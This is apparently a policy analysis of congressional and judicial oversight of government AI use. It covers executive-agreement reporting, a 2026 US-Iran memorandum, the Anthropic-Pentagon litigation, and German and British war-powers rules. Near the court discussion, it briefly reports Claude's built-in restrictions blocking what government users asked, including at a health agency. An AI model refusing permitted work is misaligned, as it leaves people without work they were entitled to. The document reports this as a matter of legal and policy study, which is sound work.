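In a February 2026 report to Congress, the State Department described the legal authority for an agreement with Cameroon on sharing specimens by citing two statutes. The entry also gives the agreement's title and the dates it was signed and entered into force. A reader can check the statutes to see whether Congress gave the president the power to make the agreement, but cannot learn from the entry why officials thought it was a good idea.

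### Late reports and blanket explanations

Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith examined the older system in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020). According to Hollis, they found that the State Department often reported agreements late and gave perfunctory or ambiguous legal justifications. In a separate article, they described presidents' growing use of non-binding agreements, which the Act did not then cover. Hollis credits the two articles with prompting Congress to amend the Act.

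Compliance is still poor. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that State reported 90 of the 311 commitments late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after officials concluded it. GAO estimated that State met the 120-day publication deadline only 53 percent of the time overall, including 78 percent for non-binding instruments and 38 percent for binding agreements.

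These figures don't show whether the amendment improved compliance, because the deadlines are now shorter and the law covers more documents. They also leave out classified agreements and anything agencies never reported to State. State does not ask agencies to confirm that they have reported everything, and it rejected GAO's recommendation to do so.

State also still gives little legal explanation for non-binding instruments. It has used the same general statement about the president's Article II powers for all of them, including a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. GAO found that State does not ask agencies for their legal authority on the form it sends them each month.

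### The 2026 memorandum with Iran

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding on June 17, 2026. The text, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), declared a permanent end to military operations "on all fronts." The United States also promised to begin lifting its naval blockade and to waive sanctions on Iranian oil immediately. The White House gave Congress the text the next day, according to Arab News' *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress* (2026).

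It was unclear at first whether the U.S.-Iran memorandum was binding. In the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, points out that words such as "undertake" suggest a legal commitment. But the text lacks the usual clauses on disputes, amendment and entry into force. The State Department later reported the memorandum as non-binding, but Congress was entitled to the text either way.

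The more serious dispute concerned the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015. That law covers any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program that commits the United States to act, whether or not it is binding. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must give Congress the text and all related materials, a certification that the agreement serves US security, and a report by the secretary of state on how well the United States can verify Iran's compliance. The president may not relax statutory sanctions during the 30-day review that follows.

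Senators from both parties said Congress had to review the deal, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). The Treasury nevertheless issued a license for Iranian oil sales on June 22, four days after Congress received the text. Kittrie considers this an apparent violation, and Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions* reached a similar view when officials disclosed the text. The administration apparently relied on an unreleased Justice Department opinion. Kittrie adds that the administration evidently did not send Congress the certification, the verification report or the side understandings. Vice President Vance called those understandings "gentlemen's agreements" and described them as partly oral.

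An article in Just Security accepted that the law delayed sanctions relief by about 35 days but argued that Congress should repeal it because the delay endangered badly needed diplomacy. The objection is reasonable because Congress was unlikely to use its review to stop the deal. Opponents would have needed enough votes to override a veto. US strikes on Iran resumed on July 7, before the 30-day review would have ended.

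The verification report is still a useful model for AI oversight because it makes the government explain how it expects to tell whether the other side is complying. If that assessment depended on software that analyzes satellite images, Congress could at least ask about it. The Case-Zablocki Act requires no such explanation for other agreements.

### Three ways AI can enter an agreement

AI can help officials draft or negotiate an agreement, supply the facts behind it, or carry it out once it takes effect.

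Foreign ministries already use AI for writing and public information. State Department staff can use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to draft, summarize and translate documents. In 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, to present consular statements written by its staff. Neither example shows that AI has chosen a country's negotiating position.

If a model drafts a clause, Congress will see the clause but not where it came from. That seems acceptable for most drafting, since officials can read and change every word before they sign. Translation is riskier because a negotiator may be able to read only one version. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a language officer to certify in a signed memorandum that both versions of a binding agreement have the same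 meaning. This rule works whether a person or a machine did the translation, because a named official is responsible for checking it.

Advice on negotiating tactics is harder to check. Jensen and colleagues found that language models recommended more or less forceful action depending on which country they were advising. If a negotiator followed biased advice and gave up too much, the text of the agreement would show the concession but not the reason for it.

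Disclosures under the Act reveal even less when AI supplies the facts behind an agreement. Suppose the United States agrees to lift sanctions because a model's analysis of satellite images indicates that a weapons plant is closed. The text would contain the promise, and State would cite the president's authority to make it. If the model had mistaken a new roof for an abandoned building, neither the text nor the citation would reveal the error. State asks for background information before an agency negotiates a binding agreement, but the items listed in the regulations concern costs and new rules, not the quality of the evidence.

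There appears to be no publicly known US agreement based on an algorithmic recommendation. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the required reports would not reveal such a basis.

Congress is more likely to learn about an algorithm that carries out the agreement, such as one that selects names for a shared watchlist or sends targeting intelligence to an ally. The Act treats annexes, side letters and implementing agreements made in conjunction with an agreement as part of its text. A scoring rule in an annex would therefore go to Congress, but test results would go only if the governments had written them into the agreement.

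### A hypothetical: a shared watchlist

Suppose a US intelligence agency and an ally agree to pool their travel records. A model gives each traveler a risk score from 0 to 100, and both governments put anyone who scores above 90 on their watchlists. They sign the arrangement on March 3, and it takes effect that day.

The regulations name the "pooling of data" as something that can make an arrangement an international agreement, provided that the governments intend to be legally bound. If they do, the agency must consult State before signing and send it the text by March 18. State must report it to Congress by April 30. The duties change if the governments call the arrangement non-binding or if a different agency signs it:

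| Version | What Congress receives under the Act | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Binding and classified | Text and legal authority, with a classified annex | Nothing |
| Binding and unclassified | Text and legal authority | The same by July 1, unless an exception applies |
| Non-binding, under an intelligence agency's authorities | Nothing | Nothing |
| Non-binding, signed by the customs agency for law enforcement | Text if officials judge it significant or a committee leader asks for it | Text if Congress was entitled to it and no exception applies |

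The governments could therefore run the same algorithm on the same records without reporting it under the Act if they made the arrangement non-binding. The intelligence committees might still hear about it, because a separate law requires the president to keep them informed of intelligence activities, but the foreign affairs committees might not.

The customs agency's version could also escape notice. The regulations provide that routine information sharing for law enforcement is not significant "on that basis alone," even if it includes Americans' personal information. A committee leader could still demand the text, but only if they knew the arrangement existed.

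Suppose that after six months the two governments lower the cutoff from 90 to 80, and the watchlist grows from 2,000 people to 12,000. If a binding text had set the cutoff at 90, the change would count as a new agreement, and State would have to report it. If the text had left the cutoff to a technical working group, State might not have to report anything. Retraining the model could also add thousands of people to the watchlist without changing the cutoff or the text. Congress would still have an accurate copy of the agreement, but its understanding of the agreement's effects would be out of date.

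### Faster agreements in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

Section 230 of the defense bill that the U.S. House of Representatives received on December 8 is titled "Modified and streamlined process for developing, negotiating, and concluding certain international agreements." It is among the bill's provisions on research and testing, which suggests it concerns joint technology projects with allies.

The Pentagon can use international agreements to develop a military system with a foreign partner, for example, according to GAO's *International Agreements* (2026). Under *DoD Instruction 5530.03*, Pentagon officials need authorization from both the State Department and their own department before they negotiate an agreement.

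Section 230's title does not show which of these steps the section would shorten. Removing duplicate reviews inside the Pentagon would leave the Case-Zablocki Act's duties unchanged. Letting the Pentagon skip consulting the State Department would matter more, because it would remove an outside check on agreements such as one to build targeting software with an ally. Congress would still be entitled to the text of a binding agreement unless the section also changed the reporting rules.

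### Should officials have to disclose AI's role?

Executive branch lawyers would probably object that the president controls diplomacy. Galbraith (2022), in *The Runaway Presidential Power over Diplomacy*, accepts that the president alone represents the country abroad and recognizes foreign states. She sees a much weaker case for exclusive presidential control over what diplomats discuss, who conducts diplomacy and what Congress may learn about it. Presidents claim that control anyway. In 2020 the Trump administration cited its diplomatic powers when it refused to release a report on car imports that Congress had required by law.

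The Supreme Court has said that only the president may conduct negotiations, but the Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that the Court did not need to say this to decide the case before it. An early precedent for secrecy dates from 1796, when President Washington refused to give the House of Representatives his instructions for negotiating a treaty with Britain, though he had already shown the papers to the Senate.

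A duty to disclose every question negotiators asked a model would resemble the House's demand in 1796. It could reveal how far the United States was willing to compromise, and officials might stop using a helpful tool for fear of creating embarrassing records. A short statement after signing would intrude much less. It could identify any important fact that came mainly from an algorithm and name the official who checked it. Galbraith argues that Congress has a strong claim to set policy goals before negotiations and to control certain results afterward. A report on a finished agreement is closer to that role than a demand for negotiating instructions is.

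Some secrecy would still be necessary. A government that knew which model the United States used to monitor its weapons plants could try to fool that model, and might face it again in the next negotiation. The State Department could put such details in the classified annex that the Act already allows.

The duty to disclose should not cover ordinary drafting help. If it did, nearly every report would soon contain the same sentence about AI assistance, and Congress would learn nothing from it. The "principal basis" test in the rescinded 2024 AI framework would be more workable. When an algorithm is used to carry out an agreement, Congress would also need to be told about later changes that substantially affect who is on a list or what an ally receives.

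Even a narrow duty might produce little useful information. State already explains its authority for every non-binding instrument with a single statement, and it could do the same for AI. The exclusion for defense and intelligence instruments would also have to change, or the duty would not cover many of the arrangements most likely to use algorithms. In May, Representatives Keating and Castro introduced a bill (House of Representatives, 2026) to expand what State must send to Congress, which could be a starting point for these changes.

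Nixon suggests that Congress could automatically block spending on any agreement that the State Department reports late, or keep certain commitments from taking effect until Congress has had them for a fixed period. Blocking spending would give officials a reason to meet the deadline, but it could cause the United States to break a promise, because under the regulations an agreement remains legally valid even if officials fail to follow the reporting rules. A waiting period avoids that problem because the United States has not yet begun to carry out the commitment.

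A duty to publish could also let outsiders enforce it in court. The publisher of the national security website Lawfare has sued the State Department for publishing some agreements late and others not at all. On August 31, 2026, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, reasoning that the publisher is injured when the government withholds information that a statute requires it to publish. If other courts agree, a publisher could also sue when the government fails to publish a required statement about AI, unless the government has classified the statement.

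## Can courts or suppliers enforce limits on the government's use of AI?

Courts can stop the government from breaking the law, but people harmed by a strike or secret surveillance rarely get a ruling on whether it was legal. Suppliers can write limits into their contracts, but they may not be able to see how the government uses their models. The main test of suppliers' power came in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. In August, a California judge ruled that declaration illegal. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel Pentagon decision made under a different statute. Neither court decided whether the two uses would be lawful.

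### Four barriers to a lawsuit

Plaintiffs must first show standing: a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they often spoke to people abroad who were likely targets. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or certainly would. Survivors of a strike can prove their injury more easily, but someone whom a model picked out of a database would have the same problem as the *Clapper* plaintiffs, because the agency would be unlikely to tell them.

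The political question doctrine keeps courts out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied the links and sued. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the case because it would have had to judge whether the attack was justified. A lawsuit claiming that Maven had identified the wrong building as a target would probably fail for the same reason.

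The court distinguished the wisdom of an attack from purely legal questions, such as whether the government had authority to act. If Congress required an officer to check every target recommendation and gave survivors a right to sue, a judge could decide whether an officer had checked the recommendation and would not need to reconsider the choice of target.

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. After a bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report even from the trial judge. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained no secrets about the equipment. In a case about AI, the government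 could claim the privilege for the model's test results and the log of its recommendations, the evidence a plaintiff would most need.

Judges who do rule on the merits often defer to officials' predictions about security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court gave weight to the executive's view that even this help could support violence, though it added that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." Courts defer partly because of officials' experience, so a judge would have less reason to defer to an official who had merely accepted an AI model's score. But the judge would first have to find out that the official had done so.

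### Is "the model flagged him" a good enough reason?

Courts review some security decisions, mainly when the government freezes property, restricts travel or excludes a company from contracts. The Fifth Amendment then requires due process, which normally means notice of the reasons and a fair chance to answer them. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the government's interest.

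A notice saying only that a model had flagged someone would probably fail this test, because it would give the person no facts to dispute. In 2001, in a case about an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had labeled a terrorist organization, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must give notice before applying such a label, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and allow a written reply, unless there is a particular need for urgency or secrecy. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, notes that the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule that month to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

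To be useful, notice would have to identify the facts behind the score. Lavender reportedly flagged some people for having a militant's old phone. A person who knew this was the reason could show when they bought the phone, but they could not rebut a bare score of 92 out of 100. With some models, officials might not know which facts produced the score. They would then need other evidence to justify the decision and could treat the flag only as a reason to investigate.

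Two cases outside national security suggest how courts might treat such a score. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court ruled that judges could consider a risk score calculated by a secret method when sentencing, if the score did not determine the sentence and came with warnings about its limits. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue a due process claim because they could not check the secret calculations behind scores that could be used to fire them. Neither decision binds a court in a security case, but together they suggest that courts are more likely to accept an unexplained score as one piece of evidence than as the only basis for a decision.

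Classified evidence makes this harder. In *Al Haramain v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had violated due process by freezing an Oregon charity's assets without adequately explaining why. The court suggested remedies such as an unclassified summary but let the freeze stand because better procedures would not have changed the result. A judge could examine a model's error rate in private. If most of the model's flags were wrong, as in the earlier screening example, a flag alone would be very weak evidence.

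Removing a name from a list may not settle the dispute either. The government took Yonas Fikre, an American, off the no-fly list and declared that it would not put him back on based on current information. In 2024 the Supreme Court let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would refrain from listing him again. A retrained AI model could flag a person again after removal, for a reason that neither side had considered.

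These protections mostly benefit Americans and others with substantial ties to the United States. Foreigners abroad generally cannot claim them. People targeted in a missile strike get no hearing beforehand, whatever their nationality.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

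That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March.

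Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

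The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formally designated the company on March 3 under two statutes. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

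Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In California, on March 26, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the other statute. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military AI during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

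### What the August judgment decided

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on speech, due process and administrative law.

On speech, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it publicly. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. She was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern.

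On due process, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. A response might have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

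On administrative law, she held that the statute was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary and did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assigned it to the undersecretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

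Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump's order exceeded presidential power, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. Judge Lin did not decide whether the government may lawfully use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The judgment therefore protected Anthropic from punishment for its criticism but did not oblige anyone to accept the company's limits on how its AI is used.

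### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
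| Whether Anthropic posed it | No reasonable basis to suspect sabotage | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion |
| Speech | Retaliation for public criticism | Response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Due process | Notice should have come first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The different wording of the statutes helps explain why the courts disagreed about Anthropic's status, but not why they disagreed about speech, since both considered the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies on timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept seeking more work with it until the contract talks broke down.

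That timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's views alone did not cause the exclusion. It explains the wider penalties less convincingly, because agencies with no military work had little reason to drop Claude over a Pentagon contract dispute. Lin was reviewing those penalties, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

The courts also described Claude differently. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin found that in one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, not the one made for national security work. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the military's version, although the two versions share some training methods.

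Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorize the Pentagon's action, and she did not decide the speech claim. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. Contractors may also become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

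On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed her August judgment.

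### Who should decide what Claude may do?

The government argues that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. A company answers to its owners and customers, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

As an example, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If so, the objection is strong, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier's answer. The Pentagon's doubts grew after a later dispute over an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

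Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. Its case was partly technical. It believed Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. A manufacturer is well placed to know where its product fails, and refusing to sell it for an unsafe use is normal commercial behavior. The Pentagon could still run its own tests and disagree.

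Anthropic also argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Agencies can already analyze large amounts of purchased data without a court order, so a contract that allows every lawful use may allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker one for letting a supplier set the limits permanently, because another supplier might set different limits or none.

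### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised the same concerns. xAI reportedly accepted his "any lawful use" standard for classified work shortly before the February deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had agreed to principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force. But the contract wording OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, permits some of them, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so this limit could weaken without any change to the contract.

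OpenAI also described technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed them in an internal memo as "safety theater," though he was criticizing a competitor that had just won the work. The public cannot see how the safeguards perform on classified networks. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, in their personal capacities.

NSPM-11 further reduces suppliers' leverage, because its policy of buying from many suppliers makes any one company's refusal less disruptive to the government. It also calls for protection against suppliers that might disable a system, but this probably matters less in a dispute like this one, since Anthropic could not disable deployed models.

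### Can contract terms replace public law?

A supplier's strongest power is to refuse a sale. Once the government has the model, enforcement is much harder. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its AI existed only in the contract, and the company could not see the prompts that military users typed. It would probably have learned of a violation only if the government or a journalist revealed it.

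An AI supplier might not be able to enforce limits on the government's use of its model by suing for breach of contract. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from resolving a contract claim, the court should generally leave the parties where they were when the suit began. Secrecy might likewise prevent an AI supplier from proving how an agency had used its model. A person the agency had wrongly watched would be in a worse position, because they would not be a party to the contract and would probably never see it.

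Restrictions trained into a model can work without the supplier monitoring how the model is used, but they can block legitimate work, as happened at the health agency. They can't easily enforce a rule such as "no mass surveillance," because a model that receives one file at a time may not be able to detect that the agency is searching millions of people. An agency can also switch to a model without the restriction.

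Contracts are more useful for obtaining information that a general law cannot supply. They can require a supplier to disclose test results and known weaknesses, and the agency to report failures. A supplier could also insist on new tests before the military uses its model for a different task. Such terms would help officials make better decisions without giving the company a say in particular operations.

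Senator Slotkin's proposed prohibitions would ban much of what Anthropic's two limits rule out, but as statutes they would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including open-source software that it can run without negotiating with anyone. Overseers would still need records of how the military used the model, and the prohibitions would need to be enforceable without relying on a secretly monitored person to find out and sue.

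## How do other democracies and international bodies set the limits?

No democracy appears to require its parliament to approve an attack just because AI helped to plan it. But some general rules abroad cover AI better than US law does. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments even if German soldiers face little danger. British military rules apply to software that recommends targets, and European courts have limited how governments analyze data they already hold. International agreements set fewer limits, because most exclude national security or create no legal duties.

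### Germany's vote before deployment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1994) held that the government must get approval from the Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, before it sends armed forces on missions abroad, with few exceptions. Under a 2005 statute, the government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, capabilities, duration and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it. SWP (2013), a Berlin research institute, notes that the Bundestag can also revoke its approval.

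The rule applies even when Germany is helping a NATO ally under attack, according to Bundestag Research Services' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025). The Bundestag would find it hard to refuse, because refusing would probably conflict with Germany's treaty obligations. If Germany itself is attacked, parliament declares a "state of defense," which also authorizes the use of the armed forces.

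*Deployment of German soldiers in AWACS aircraft over Turkey* (2008), a ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, held that the Bundestag must approve a deployment if there is a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will be involved in armed conflict. The case concerned German crew members on NATO surveillance planes over Turkey in spring 2003, around the start of the Iraq war. The court found that the government should have asked the Bundestag first. The planes carried no weapons, but the judges reasoned that people who supply important information for the use of weapons, or who can order their use, are involved in an armed operation even if they are unarmed.

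That reasoning applies well to decision-support systems. If German soldiers abroad ran a system like Maven and passed its target recommendations to an ally, they would be supplying this kind of information. It is less certain that the Bundestag would have to approve the same work done from a base in Germany.

The rule also covers armed drones, according to the German Ministry of Defence's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag* (2020), a report to parliament on whether to buy them. The ministry saw no constitutional difference between drones and other weapons. But it was writing about aircraft that military pilots fly remotely, usually from within the area of operations, and it distinguished these from autonomous weapons, which the government opposed.

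If the uncrewed boat that returned fire on its own had been German, the legal issue would be whether German soldiers were involved, not whether they were in danger. A sailor monitoring the boat from 500 miles away would probably count as involved. If nobody was monitoring it, the government could argue that no soldier was involved. That argument seems weak, because someone must have ordered the patrol and set the rules for firing, but no German court appears to have ruled on it.

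### When the operation ends before the vote

In February 2011, German soldiers flew German citizens and others out of Libya as fighting spread. The government did not ask for Parliament's approval, even afterward, and the Green party's parliamentary group sued. The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) rejected the group's application. In its press release, the court explained that the evacuation had required approval but "was over before Parliament could be called upon."

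The German government may act first when danger is imminent, but it must seek approval as soon as possible. If the operation has already ended, the government only has to inform the Bundestag promptly and fully. That is sensible for a rescue but more worrying for air strikes, since a campaign at the pace of the first day's attacks on Iran could also end before a vote. The government would at least have to show that it couldn't wait, and the court could examine whether that was true.

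In a case about a European Union naval mission, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) also held that a government that withholds required information from the Bundestag must say so and give reasons. The ruling concerned parliament's rights in EU matters, but a similar duty for military AI would let lawmakers know that a test report existed even if they could not read it.

The Bundestag appears never to have rejected a request to deploy armed forces, though governments may avoid making requests they expect to lose. In *Völkerrechtliche, verfassungsrechtliche und ethische Bewertung einer möglichen Bewaffnung ferngeführter, unbemannter Luftfahrzeugsysteme*, a statement for a Bundestag hearing, Marxsen doubts that the vote is an adequate legal check. Most members support the government, and rejecting its request would mean publicly breaking with it. The Constitutional Court can protect parliament's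 right to vote but generally does not review whether the deployment itself is lawful. Marxsen also thinks armed drones are likely to make governments more willing to deploy forces, because they expect fewer casualties of their own.

The Bundestag also has a say in what the military buys. Germany debated armed drones for years before deciding to acquire them, and in February 2026 the Bundestag approved the purchase of drones with built-in warheads, subject to conditions, according to *Kamikaze drones for the German Armed Forces* (2026). Conditions on a purchase can apply to every later mission, including those too short for the Bundestag to vote on.

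### Britain's weaker convention

The British government can go to war without a parliamentary vote under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that come from the Crown instead of Parliament. According to E-International Relations, no codified procedure requires it to ask for approval. But since the House of Commons voted on the Iraq war in 2003, governments have often sought its approval by convention, a political custom that courts do not enforce.

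The House of Commons Library's *UK foreign intervention* (2015) lists the votes that followed. In 2011 the Commons approved military action in Libya by 557 to 13, but only after the action had begun. In 2013 it rejected action in Syria by 285 to 272, and in 2014 it approved air strikes in Iraq by 524 to 43. According to Strong's *Does Parliament decide on war*, the Syria vote made David Cameron the first prime minister since 1782 to lose a vote on military action. He accepted the result, although no law obliged him to.

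Governments have also acted without a vote. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* gives two examples: a non-combat deployment to Mali in 2013 and missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018. The convention appears weaker than it was a decade ago, according to The Independent, and special forces are exempt from it, according to the briefing *Mind the Gap*. UK Parliament reported that a Commons committee proposed setting out Parliament's role in a formal resolution in 2019, but the convention remains uncodified.

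A Royal Air Force drone strike tested the convention in August 2015. It killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State, in Syria, where the Commons had not yet approved any British strikes. Cameron told the Commons about it more than two weeks later and called it self-defense. The case shows that a government can carry out an unmanned strike first and explain it afterward, and nothing in the convention suggests that using AI to choose the target would change this. The case doesn't show that drones are exempt, because the government might have made the same claim about a strike by a crewed aircraft.

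US forces' use of British bases in the war with Iran exposed another gap. A member of Parliament asked whether Britain could refuse individual targets. A defense minister replied that the agreement covered limited defensive action against Iranian missile facilities, and declined to give more information, citing operational security (Parallel Parliament, *Iran*, 2026). On March 23, another member asked the defense secretary to let the Commons vote on the use of the bases (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

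Two bills from individual members would address this. One, listed by Parallel Parliament (2026), would let Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversee US operations from British bases. The other, UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, would require approval before Britain deployed forces "and military equipment" for armed conflict or let another country use its bases for that purpose. Including equipment would make it harder to argue that a mission without troops needs no vote. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and neither appears to have become law.

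### JSP 936 and the Lords inquiry

Britain has more detailed rules for military AI than for going to war. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across the department. Unlike the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it explicitly covers decision-support systems, including software that recognizes objects in surveillance images or develops courses of action. It would therefore cover a British version of Maven.

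Each use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project:

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or organization concerned, which may delegate the decision |

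AI used in "kinetic effects," such as strikes, gets special attention, and project teams must refer it to the ministry's AI policy unit when the risk is high enough. If a system in use causes severe harm or behaves outside acceptable limits, the military must stop using it until officials have reviewed it. Documents and images produced with AI must be labeled as such. For riskier systems, officials should record why they chose AI over existing technology. Every major part of the ministry must send the second permanent secretary an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check.

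The approval level depends on the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. A team that is too optimistic about human reviewers, for example, could give its system a lower risk rating and avoid senior scrutiny. The rules apply to projects, not to each strike, and set no minimum time for checking a target. The ministry can "tailor" requirements that a system can't meet, provided it assesses and manages the added risk.

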